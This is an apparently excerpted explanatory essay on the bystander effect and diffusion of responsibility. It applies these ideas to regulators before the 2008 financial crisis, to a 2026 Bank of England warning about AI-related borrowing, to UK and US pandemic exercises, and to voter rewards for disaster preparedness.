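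People are moderately less likely to help when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found an average effect of −0.35 standard deviations. If half of all people would help when alone, an effect of this size means that about 35% would help with others present. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when the attacker was present, and when the bystanders knew one another. Fischer and colleagues suggest that danger weakens the effect because people recognise such emergencies faster and more clearly, and because they may welcome other bystanders as physical support.

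In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, the presence of another person reduced helping much less when the danger was greater. The Psychologist reports that participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

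Evidence from real public conflicts is even more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 conflicts, from heated arguments to serious violence, in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 91% of them, and on average nearly four did. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would step in by about 10%.

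Philpot and colleagues make clear that this does not refute the bystander effect, because they did not compare people in company with people alone. An average of about 16 bystanders were present, and if 16 people act independently, each needs only a 14% chance of stepping in for the victim to have a 91% chance of help. All 16 could be far more hesitant than they would be alone, and the victim would still probably get help.

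Broad definitions may also have inflated the 91% figure. A calming gesture counted as an intervention, and anybody nearby counted as a bystander, so some may have been friends of the people fighting. But the cameras recorded no sound, so the researchers could not count anyone who only shouted or threatened to call the police.

### How a slow trend differs from an emergency

Salt in groundwater is a less obvious emergency than a person choking or begging for help. A post on LSE Business Review applies all three psychological mechanisms to global warming. It suggests, for example, that people put off buying a heat pump partly because they would look foolish if the danger proved a false alarm. A reader objected that the real cause is the billions of dollars spent persuading people there is no problem. The post has no data that could settle this, and both could be right, since campaigns that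 spread doubt make it easier to misread other people's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The post also suggests, probably too literally, that people divide their responsibility by the number of bystanders, which is 7.7 billion for global warming. Campos-Mercade cites two laboratory studies with groups of up to 300, in which people's behaviour did not depend on group size once groups were very large.

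Ambiguity is the difference that most clearly favours inaction. If people are readier to help when the danger is plain, a trend still at 40% of its threshold should allow plenty of pluralistic ignorance and fear of raising a false alarm. Because the salt never visibly becomes an emergency, people can stay calm without seeming strange.

The pace matters to free-riders as well. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, considered people who can observe one another and must decide how long to wait for somebody else to go first, while the delay costs them something. In the simplest case, with N identical people, a cost c of going first and a loss k to each person for every month of delay, waiting is worthwhile as long as the hope of saving c makes up for losing k. The average wait until somebody acts is then

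(N − 1)c ÷ (Nk) months

Suppose that taking up the pipeline would mean 60 hours of unpleasant work for any of the seven people at the salt meeting. If a month's delay harms each of them as much as losing four hours, they will wait about 13 months on average before one of them takes it up. If it harms them as much as losing one hour, they will wait more than four years. Every second of delay matters during a seizure, but a slow trend with a threshold can do almost no harm for years, and anyone who counts only this month's losses will keep waiting past the latest start date.

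But a slow trend also gives people time to talk to each other, which the women on the intercom could not do. In six months, a mayor can easily find out whether the others are worried and whether anyone has started on the pipeline. That should reduce pluralistic ignorance and the belief that somebody must already be dealing with the problem. It will not do much to change what Dev does, since Dev can still wait out the six months.

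Officials also usually know one another, which should make them readier to act, according to Fischer and colleagues' results. But familiarity may also make a mistake more embarrassing. A mayor who campaigns for a $100 million pipeline and then sees the salt concentration stop rising will be reminded of it for years, while someone who overreacts in front of strangers can leave and forget it.

Having more people makes action more likely only when one person is enough. If each of the seven independently has a 20% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does is 79%. If all seven must agree to pay, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all do is 48%. Inviting more people to the meeting can therefore raise the chance that someone rings the ministry while lowering the chance that the region builds the pipeline.

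## Diffusion of responsibility among institutions before the 2008 financial crisis

The participants in the bystander experiments decided for themselves, but most people who attend a briefing represent an organisation. The staff of a bank regulator, and the members of the committee that decides what it does, can feel less responsible even though the regulator has a legal mandate and, as an institution, cannot itself feel less responsible because the central bank received the same warning.

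Something like the bystander effect can occur among institutions only if several of them are able to act, each knows that the others are aware of the problem, and none has an exclusive mandate to deal with it. Diffusion of responsibility therefore cannot explain inaction when one body is solely in charge, or when no body has the power to act because the necessary law is missing. Even when all three conditions hold, attributing inaction to diffusion requires some evidence that a body would have done more on its own.

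The years before the 2008 financial crisis are a useful test of diffusion of responsibility, because several institutions warned publicly about debt and risk, and it is fairly clear who held which powers. They are less useful for testing whether a threshold encourages people to wait, because the best-known warnings described trends without giving a level at which trouble would start.

### Open secrets at work

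Inside an organisation, somebody has to pass a warning upwards before anyone can act on it. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, argue that employees feel less responsible for telling managers about a problem when their colleagues know about it too. In their survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, employees were less willing to raise problems they thought were common knowledge. A survey cannot establish the cause, but the idea was also supported by a laboratory experiment with 163 students and a study in which 440 American workers responded to an imaginary situation.

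Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) reports that the result held after accounting for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good, which addresses the two most obvious alternative explanations. Free-riding is harder to exclude, because someone who wants to avoid an awkward conversation with the boss also benefits if a colleague has it instead.

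Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when an employee's coworkers were on good terms with management, since they could easily raise the matter themselves. A junior bank supervisor in 2006 who thought mortgage lending was excessive and knew that the governor of the central bank regularly saw the finance minister would have been in a similar position.

These studies measured whether each person was willing to speak, not whether the managers found out. As with the seizure, a group can be as likely to raise the alarm as one person, even if each member is more reluctant than someone alone would be. Managers will remain unaware of a problem that many people know about only if those people become very reluctant to speak, or if they all hold back for the same reason.

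### Many hands and bystander states

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for a bad result. Blaming the minister in charge may punish someone who knew nothing about it, while blaming the whole department holds no individual accountable. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and what they could have foreseen.

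In *The duality of shared responsibility*, the international lawyer André Nollkaemper (2018) connects Thompson's concern, blame after the event, with the bystander effect, which concerns action before it. He argues that if nobody can be held responsible afterwards, each party may feel less obliged to act beforehand. He calls this plausible but does not test it, and he points out that it assumes states care about their legal obligations.

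Nollkaemper applies the problem to states and international organisations. A treaty or principle can place a duty on a group without specifying who has to do what, as with the "responsibility to protect" populations from mass atrocities. Outsiders may also be unable to find out who did what, for example in the US programme of secretly transferring terrorism suspects, in which 54 states took part. Governments can blur responsibility on purpose or push it onto others. After the 1995 genocide in Srebrenica, the Netherlands and the United Nations both denied responsibility for making people leave the UN compound there, and in effect blamed each other.

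States that stand by during atrocities seem the closest parallel to the students on the intercom. In *'Failures to protect' in international law*, Nollkaemper (2015) explains that the International Court of Justice requires states with influence over the perpetrators to do what they reasonably can to prevent genocide. Whether a state has enough influence depends partly on its distance from the events and its political ties. In many crises, China, Russia, the United States and the European Union could each have enough influence, so each can say that the others should act.

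The parallel is imperfect because international law sharply limits what a state may do by itself about atrocities elsewhere. A student could leave her room and get help, but a government that stays out of a foreign war may be leaving responsibility to other governments or obeying the law, and is often doing both.

Vague responsibility can even be useful. Nollkaemper suggests that some governments join a collective effort only because they will not have to take the blame alone, and that action without clear responsibility may be better than none. If so, a treaty that specifies exactly who must answer for failure could lose some of the participants it needs.

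### Warnings from 2005 to 2007

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke to central bankers and economists at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. His paper in *The Greenspan Era* (Rajan, 2005) described two steep trends. Credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's failure to pay, had grown from about 5% of bank lending to the private sector in 2001 to over 30% in 2004. Assets held across borders had grown to 140% of world output, from 20% in 1970.

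His main concern was how the financial industry paid people. Investment managers gained more from good results than they lost from bad ones, so they had reason to take risks that paid off in most years and occasionally ended in disaster. Someone who insures loans against default, for example, collects premiums every year and appears to be beating the market until a borrower fails. Managers also had reason to copy one another, because a manager who loses money along with everybody else can usually find another job.

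Banks were selling many of their loans but often keeping the riskiest portion. They had also come to rely on being able to trade in a crisis, when trading tends to become difficult. Rajan concluded that these changes might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown".

Rajan left open who should do what about the trend he described. He began by saying that these were his personal views, and *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005), the full paper, carries a similar disclaimer. He told the audience that many of them had the job of recognising the broad trend and working out how to deal with it, while he would only speculate about remedies. He suggested, for example, that investment managers should keep perhaps 10% of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after leaving. But he also said that policymakers could not plead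 uncertainty forever if the consequences of inaction were large enough.

The Bank of England was also worried, and in 2006 it began to concentrate on a small number of weaknesses in the financial system. The six it analysed in *A new approach to assessing risks to financial stability* included household debt and low risk premia, meaning investors were accepting little extra return for taking risks. In its April 2007 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank asked firms in the markets concerned to stay alert to the dangers and to include them in their stress tests, in which a firm calculates how it would cope with a bad year.

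Two months later, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation in Basel that serves central banks, published its annual report. In the *Daily Telegraph* article *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree*, Evans-Pritchard (2007) presented the report as a warning about a dangerous credit bubble. The BIS pointed out that virtually nobody foresaw the Depression of the 1930s, and that exuberant growth had come before each of several later crises.

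Other readers could find a calmer message in the overview of the BIS's *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007), which describes strong global growth and a US slowdown due largely to housing. In the conclusion, as summarised in Skeptical Speculator's *BIS annual report* (2007), the BIS raised at least four sets of concerns but admitted that it had little ability to calculate how likely they were. The Financial Express' *BIS urges tightening of monetary policy* (2007) opens with the news that the world economy was in good health. The BIS did at least recommend tighter monetary policy to the central banks that could carry it out.

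It had also been giving such warnings for about a decade, according to TWN. A central banker who had heard them year after year while growth continued had some reason to discount the next one.

| Warning | Main audience | What it suggested | Power of the person or body giving it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajan, August 2005 | Central bankers and economists | Rules on managers' pay, wider supervision, more gradual changes in interest rates | None |
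| Bank of England, April 2007 | Financial firms | Alertness and stress tests | Could set interest rates but not banks' capital |
| BIS, June 2007 | Central banks | Tighter monetary policy | None over its members |

Within weeks of the BIS report, markets for mortgage-backed securities seized up, and in September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw money from Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed a year later. In October 2007, John Gieve, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that a repricing of risk had been due but neither firms nor authorities had expected it to be so fast and fierce (Langton, 2007, *Repricing of risk tests resilience of financial system, Bank of England says*).

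### Who could have acted

In Britain, three bodies shared responsibility for financial stability under a 1997 agreement. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks and set how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) each had to hold. The Bank of England monitored the financial system as a whole but could not order a bank to hold more capital. The Treasury was responsible for the law and public money. Their officials met regularly, so each body knew that the others were watching.

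Diffusion of responsibility seems only a partial fit here, because only the FSA could have raised capital requirements. The Bank knew that risk was underpriced across whole markets but had no direct means of making banks safer, while the FSA looked mainly at one bank at a time. The task of seeing a danger and the power to act on it belonged to different organisations, so the problem was a gap in the law as much as an unwillingness to act.

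The Bank of England (2007) wrote in its October report that it, the FSA and other official bodies had been questioning the price of risk "for some time". The danger was therefore widely known. Traders and fund managers had told the Bank that they shared its concern but feared losing market share if they held back. A firm in that position would be better off if it and its rivals all became more cautious together, but worse off if it did so alone, much like the players who would not buy the expensive chips. It keeps taking risks for that reason, rather than because it is waiting for somebody else to raise the alarm.

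Institutions' confidence in their own risk management also played a part. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2008) notes that even sophisticated institutions that thought risk was underpriced had trusted their risk management systems.

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked economists in London why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. Tim Besley and Peter Hennessy replied on behalf of the British Academy in July 2009, after a discussion among economists, officials, bankers and others. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, though not its form, timing or ferocity. They added that most of those involved seemed to have been doing their own jobs properly, but that they had missed how their separate work added up to a set of linked imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction".

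Besley and Hennessy's main conclusion in the letter was that many bright people had failed to imagine the risk to the system as a whole. This is not diffusion of responsibility, because people can't leave a danger to others if they haven't imagined it. The letter is still often read as support for diffusion of responsibility, and its phrase about jurisdiction does fit that reading.

### Disbelief and other explanations

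The best evidence of disbelief is Donald Kohn's reply on the day of Rajan's speech, *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005). Kohn, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, thought that the new markets had probably made the economy safer. He argued that banks had spread their risks more widely, and that large falls in share prices between 2001 and 2003 had not stopped the flow of credit. He added that Japan, the rich country with the worst recent financial troubles, had the old bank-based system that Rajan thought safest. Kohn also expected employers to stop managers from taking reckless risks, and he doubted that rules on pay would work, because companies had got around an earlier rule by granting stock options.

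Kohn understood the warning, and his arguments were serious. He accepted that investors could become complacent, but he did not think Rajan had shown that the government needed to intervene in pay. He was like an official in the salt case who examines the chart and concludes that the wells are getting fresher.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reached a similar diagnosis in 2011 after reviewing the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007. It blamed groupthink, weak analysis and a general belief that large rich economies were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. It also found that the Fund's culture discouraged staff from expressing contrary views. Staff may have kept quiet out of fear or because they thought speaking up was futile, the two motives the voice study tried to exclude, so their silence is poor evidence that they were leaving the matter to one another.

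The Federal Reserve's slow use of one power makes disbelief look more important than diffusion of responsibility, at least in the United States. In 1994 Congress authorized the Federal Reserve to write rules against unfair mortgage lending that would bind all lenders, including those that other agencies supervised. No other agency could write such rules for the whole market, so the Federal Reserve could not expect one to do it. It did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, by which time much of the damage was done. Kohn's speech suggests why. He described a doctrine, which he attributed to Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, that private firms generally protect themselves well and that regulation can weaken their incentive to do so.

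Industry influence is harder to separate from disbelief in the warnings. Banks that profited from the boom had reason to spread the view that it was safe, and officials may have sincerely adopted that view. The IMF economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel later found that American lenders that lobbied more on mortgage rules also made riskier loans. This correlation does not show that lobbying changed any official's mind, but it makes it less likely that weak regulation was simply an intellectual mistake.

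Officials may also have been avoiding blame. A regulator who stops a boom gets blamed for lost jobs and houses people cannot buy, and can never prove that a crash would have followed. Publishing a general warning is much safer, because the institution can later cite it as proof that it did its job. Nollkaemper describes how organisations can spread tasks among themselves so that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. But the Bank of England's warnings in 2006 and 2007 do not show whether its officials wanted to protect themselves or had no stronger measure available.

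Lack of legal power mattered for some products. A US law passed in 2000 put most credit default swaps largely beyond the reach of regulators, so no agency had clear authority to restrain the market between 2001 and 2004, while it grew as Rajan described. But lack of power does not explain the failure to restrain mortgages, which the Federal Reserve could have regulated, or to raise the capital of British banks, which the FSA controlled.

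The number of agencies sharing responsibility clearly did not decide how well a country's banks fared. Ireland housed its central bank and bank supervisor in one organisation and had one of the worst banking crises. Australia divided the work between separate agencies and had no comparable crisis. India's central bank was also its bank supervisor, and it made property lending more expensive for banks during a boom, between 2004 and 2006. The three countries differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot settle whether shared responsibility was the main problem.

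American regulators sometimes acted together before the crisis, but slowly. In December 2005 five federal agencies proposed guidance on mortgages that let borrowers put off repaying the loan, and they issued the final version in October 2006. Ten months is a long time in a lending boom, and guidance is weaker than a rule. The delay and the weak response seem to reflect the difficulty of getting several agencies to agree more than each agency's assumption that another was handling the problem.

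Diffusion of responsibility probably contributed somewhat to inaction in Britain, where officials at three bodies had the same worry and shared the work of addressing it. But disbelief and gaps in legal power explain more of the inaction, and nobody has shown that any of the three bodies would have done more without the other two.

### The case for overlapping mandates

Having several agencies watch for danger can also make a country safer, because one may catch what another misses. If each of two agencies independently misses a danger 20% of the time, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

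Before the crisis, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits in American banks, resisted plans that would have let the largest banks use their own risk models to justify holding less capital. It helped keep in place a simple minimum ratio of capital to total assets. If a single regulator had been in charge of bank capital, that objection might have remained an internal memo.

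The calculation depends on the two agencies making different mistakes. Suppose each agency still misses 20% of dangers, but half of its misses are dangers that both agencies miss because of a shared belief, such as that house prices never fall nationwide. About 11% of dangers then escape both agencies, and adding more agencies with the same belief cannot reduce that figure below 10%. The IMF evaluators' finding of groupthink therefore weakens the case for extra watchdogs, unless the new ones hire different people or use different methods.

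Having a backup can also make each agency less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan has raised this problem about nuclear facilities, where adding a second guard force may lead the first to relax. If two agencies each miss 45% of dangers because they rely on each other, together they miss about 20%, the same as one careful agency working alone. The second agency still improves safety if each misses less than about 45%.

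Kohn gave a different reason for having several regulators for the same function. He thought competition between them could prevent excessive caution, and that this might outweigh the danger of a "competition in laxity". In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved its bank from one federal supervisor to another with a reputation for being more accommodating. Overlap of this kind lets firms choose their supervisor and adds no safety. In the nuclear and aircraft examples, by contrast, each guard or engine works whether or not the others do.

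Overlapping mandates seem to help agencies notice a danger if the agencies think differently and any one of them can issue a warning. They help much less when every agency must consent to the response. A country could have several agencies watch for dangers but make one of them responsible for responding.

### The Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing

Britain reformed its own system along those lines. The FSA no longer exists, and a Financial Policy Committee at the Bank of England now has a duty to identify, monitor and act on risks to the whole financial system. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the committee's members include the Bank's governor, the deputy governor responsible for supervising banks and the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave. A Treasury official attends without a vote.

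On 26 November 2026 this committee warned about the money companies are borrowing to build AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and explains that it links different parts of the financial system, so trouble in one is more likely to spread. The largest cloud-computing companies were on course to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that these companies' total debts and commitments now exceed $4 trillion, many of them off their balance sheets. The Bank expects the companies to need even more financing in 2027.

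That trend is steep. The Bank describes what could set off a crisis, such as lower expectations of AI companies' future revenue, but the report's overall summary again gives no threshold of borrowing at which someone would have to step in, so nobody could use it to calculate the latest date to start acting. Any such threshold might be spurious, though, because the danger depends on who holds the debt and how much AI companies eventually earn, and the Bank says it cannot easily assess the hidden commitments.

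The clearest audience for the warning is the committee itself, which can influence how much capital British banks hold. On the day of the warning, it announced that regulators would consult on lower requirements for the major banks' domestic lending, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). In December 2025 it had already reduced its benchmark for bank capital from around 14% to around 13% of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with £100 billion of such assets, that means around £13 billion of its highest-quality capital instead of £14 billion. *Bank of England to relax capital rules despite risks warning* (Norman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Bank had also combined a warning with plans to loosen the rules.

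This is less contradictory than it looks, because the committee considers British banks well capitalised, the latest change concerns domestic lending, and the committee warned that cutting requirements much further would risk instability. Banks could be safe enough even if American technology companies' bonds are unsafe. Still, nothing in the capital rules suggests that the committee considers the danger urgent.

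The committee has no authority over most of the other people who could reduce the risk. It cannot tell Microsoft how much to borrow or an American pension fund which bonds to buy. When the Bank discussed slow reforms to the market for British government bonds in December 2025, it told investors to be ready for shocks in the meantime (Insurance Journal, 2025). It had asked something similar of financial firms in April 2007. In the United States, where the hyperscalers have their headquarters, the committee's nearest counterpart is the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The council brings together the heads of several agencies, none of whom has to respond to a warning from London.

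## Pandemic warnings that ordered no one to act

Governments that rehearsed for a pandemic in the 2010s found out within a few years how good their preparations were, whereas it is too early to tell whether the Bank of England is right to worry about AI borrowing. The record of their preparations is also unusually detailed, because investigators have since obtained minutes, letters and lists of unfinished tasks.

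People use the word "warning" for different kinds of message. In this section, a warning is a statement that something may happen, an alarm is a statement that it is happening, and an order is a statement of what the audience must do. In the salt case, "the wells could become undrinkable" is a warning, "the eastern well is undrinkable this morning" is an alarm, and a permit that obliges the water company to shut the well is an order. An alarm is harder to doubt than a warning, but it doesn't establish who must shut the well unless someone has set a trigger, which attaches an order to the alarm in advance.

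### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local agencies and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. For three days they acted as if the UK were in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

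The agency was much less clear about who should do something about it. The exercise report, which the government later published as Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), contains 22 lessons and suggests that the appropriate organisations review them "to assess if any further action is appropriate". Here is how the lessons divide up the work:

| Who should do the work | Lessons | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
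| One body in the lead | 3 | The Department for Education should study the effects of closing schools |
| Several named bodies | 5 | Seven departments should review how the country would manage excess deaths |
| All organisations | 2 | Everyone should examine staff absence |
| No particular body | 12 | Someone should look into expanding social care |

None of the 22 has a deadline. One of the twelve in the last row is to treat pandemic planning as a multi-agency responsibility, which is sensible but gives no agency an immediate task.

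The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) later traced what became of the lessons. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, noted at a ministerial committee meeting that pandemic flu was the greatest risk facing the country. The ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, run jointly by two departments, which had until early 2018 to finish its work. In August 2017 a senior official wrote that the programme lacked resources. In April 2018 two ministers reported that there was more to do and promised another update in early 2019. The board then did not meet for a year, and the ministerial committee never met again. In June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons had still not been fully implemented.

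Five months later, the UK government wrote in *Annex A* (2020) that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and that action on each had been "taken forward". Both accounts can be true, because a recommendation is "taken forward" as soon as the government starts work on it.

Some of this inaction came from relying on another body to act. According to Hallett, the Welsh government's readiness board seems to have decided to do nothing until the UK board had updated the national flu strategy. The UK board had still not done so when COVID-19 arrived. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the UK board had reassured him because it meant there was a structure to get the work done. This is close to diffusion of responsibility, although a minister who trusts a board set up for the purpose has a better excuse than a bystander who assumes a stranger has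 phoned for help.

Naming a lead body was evidently not enough to get the work done. Public Health England gave NHS England the lead on plans for a surge of patients, but surge planning for health and social care was still unfinished in January 2020. Seven departments shared the work on excess deaths, but some of it was done. Two examples prove little, but they count against the idea that the missing names in the table explain why work was left undone.

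Competition for staff explains more. From late 2018, officials moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett points out that the flu programme would have missed its deadline anyway. But Yellowhammer is a useful comparison because it also prepared for something that might never happen, and one minister told the Inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff for it. Unlike a pandemic, Brexit had a date and was in the news every day.

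Even if the government had acted on all 22 lessons, its defences would have had large gaps. The exercise started in week seven of the simulated pandemic and did not look at how to prevent a virus from spreading widely. No UK exercise before 2020 tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. South Korea had built up laboratories and isolation beds after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and Taiwan had drawn similar lessons from SARS. Both governments acted after an epidemic at home, so their record shows that people learn from real epidemics but gives little evidence about what they learn from exercises.

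### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held its own exercise, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019. In the scenario, a new flu virus spread from China to Chicago and then across the country. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part.

HHS was responsible for leading the federal response but found that it had no means of assigning tasks to other departments. It also lacked money. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) puts the immediate need for vaccines, protective equipment and other supplies at more than $10 billion, and says that emergency funding from Congress can take two months or more. Chicago's health department estimated that closing the city's schools would cost about $40 million a week. States were therefore less likely to follow federal advice on closures until they knew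 that emergency funding had been approved, and HHS could not approve it.

HHS was better than Public Health England at naming who should act. It recommended, for instance, that Congress and the White House budget office consider a $10 billion contingency fund. But it had no authority over either, and both could follow the recommendation without creating the fund.

HuffPost, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. That is a rather harsh standard, because HHS dated its report January 2020, the month the virus reached the United States, and Congress could hardly have created the fund by then. When the White House asked for emergency money on 24 February, Congress took only 11 days to provide $8.3 billion. It is harder to blame a lack of legal power for the 25 days between the World Health Organization's (WHO) declaration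 of an emergency and that request.

Both countries held many exercises. *Biodefense* (2021), by the US Government Accountability Office, counts 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 in which several federal agencies rehearsed for a biological incident. A sample of 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks contained more than 500 findings, but the agencies did not routinely work together to look for patterns in the results.

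Some of the people who would have had to act never received the warning, so their inaction should not be counted as deferral. HHS restricted its report to those who needed to know, and released it in September 2020 after a freedom of information request. In England, local authorities are responsible for social care, one of the weakest points in Cygnus, but their national association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court.

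### The alarm of 30 January 2020

On 30 January 2020, when fewer than 100 cases were known outside China, the head of the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern. This was the highest level of alarm under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. The WHO advised every country to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts.

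Under the regulations, this was only advice, and governments could ignore it without explanation. If they turned travellers away, however, they had to give the WHO their scientific reasons. The drafters reasonably wanted to protect trade and travel from panic, but their rules meant that doing nothing took less administrative work.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19 at the WHO's request, called February 2020 "a lost month". Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the Panel asking why the WHO's emergency declaration did not spur more action. The Panel found that the WHO could have declared the emergency eight days earlier. But PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reports that the Panel acknowledged the declaration had not appeared to trigger any significant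 preparation, so an earlier one might have achieved little.

Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports that the Panel considered the pandemic preventable partly because countries that acted immediately after the declaration had low death tolls. This is evidence that a warning can work without an order, though it is hard to know how much the declaration contributed. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, a month before the declaration.

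The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded in 2017 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, also acted early. It was sponsoring its first COVID-19 vaccine candidates by about 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. Nobody ordered it to do this. Unlike HHS, it existed to fund vaccines against epidemics, had money for the purpose and did not need another body's permission.

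The alarm produced little urgency in the UK. Hallett finds in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that all four governments knew up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. Yet the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair a meeting of the national crisis committee until 2 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments relied too much on the UK government to lead, although they had their own powers over public health.

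Hallett also blames misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. If she is right, the exercises may have done some harm, because a minister who hears that the country has rehearsed for a pandemic many times may not ask how the rehearsals went.

The government ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, but nobody had been in a position to order the government itself to act. The Inquiry estimated that imposing the order a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. This estimate comes from modelling, which cannot establish how well people would have obeyed when the danger was less visible.

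### How good were the warnings?

Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, worked with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto to study warnings about war, in cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. Many of the warnings they found were vague or hedged. Accounts of failures to act on warnings usually describe politicians ignoring wise experts, but Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, reports that writers on the subject tend to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively.

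Officials often hear warnings from people who want money, so they look for what the warner stands to gain. The most effective warners already had the trust of the decision-makers, a good record and a broadly similar political outlook. They understood what mattered to their audience and would take professional risks. One of the most successful warnings in the research described the human suffering and explained how it would affect important groups of voters, such as evangelical Christians. Prevention also succeeded in Macedonia in 2001, when governments that had just been through the war in Kosovo acted early against ethnic conflict.

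Meyer applies this to COVID-19. Officials in Europe were thinking of flu, and many in Britain remembered accusations that the government had overreacted to the mild swine flu of 2009. Some British scientists were content once politicians had heard and understood them, and did not press for action. Others may not have spelled out the likely number of deaths early enough. The Imperial College model that influenced policy in March 2020 compared the likely outcomes of different policies, so ministers could use it to choose between them.

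This part of the argument is weaker than the research on war because Meyer wrote it in June 2020, largely from press investigations and by analogy. The Inquiry's later evidence supports some of it. Hallett found groupthink among the advisers and too narrow a range of options for ministers. Cygnus is also a good example of an overestimated warning. Its conclusion that the country could not cope sounds stark, but nobody mentioned it at the ministers' meeting in February 2017, and Public Health England's final report is dated July. Calling Cygnus a warning that ministers heard and ignored therefore requires evidence of what they heard.

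The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* similarly complains that pandemic warnings did not specify how deadly the disease would be, roughly when it would come or what to do about it. Some of its remedies are doubtful. It advises experts to avoid words such as "could" and "might", and to add detail because people find a specific disaster more likely than a general one. Adding detail for this reason exploits a mistake, since a flood in California cannot be more likely than a flood in North America. An adviser who does so may persuade people once and then lose the trust that Meyer found so important.

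Better warnings also would not have given HHS authority over other departments. Meyer accepts that unreceptive leaders may be the main explanation, and adds that it should be clear who is responsible for acting, or not acting, on a warning.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether American voters reward governments that prepare for disasters. They combined county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They compared each county with itself over time to control for lasting differences between counties, such as how Republican they are or how exposed they are to hurricanes.

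The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. The government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief in this period and $200 million on preparedness, as one would expect if politicians had noticed which spending won votes.

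The finding does not necessarily mean that voters dislike prevention, since preparedness spending was so small that many of them may not have known about it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) used a theoretical model to show that even rational voters might refuse to reward preventive spending if they cannot tell whether it was necessary or merely benefited the politician's friends. If that is the reason, independent evidence that a measure was needed could change how people vote, but it would have little effect on voters who do not look ahead.

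Voters' memories can also be longer than "myopic" suggests. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) studied Germany's response to the 2002 Elbe flood and found that the response raised the governing party's vote by about seven percentage points in affected areas that year. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election. But voters were still rewarding relief, and the gain had disappeared by 2009.

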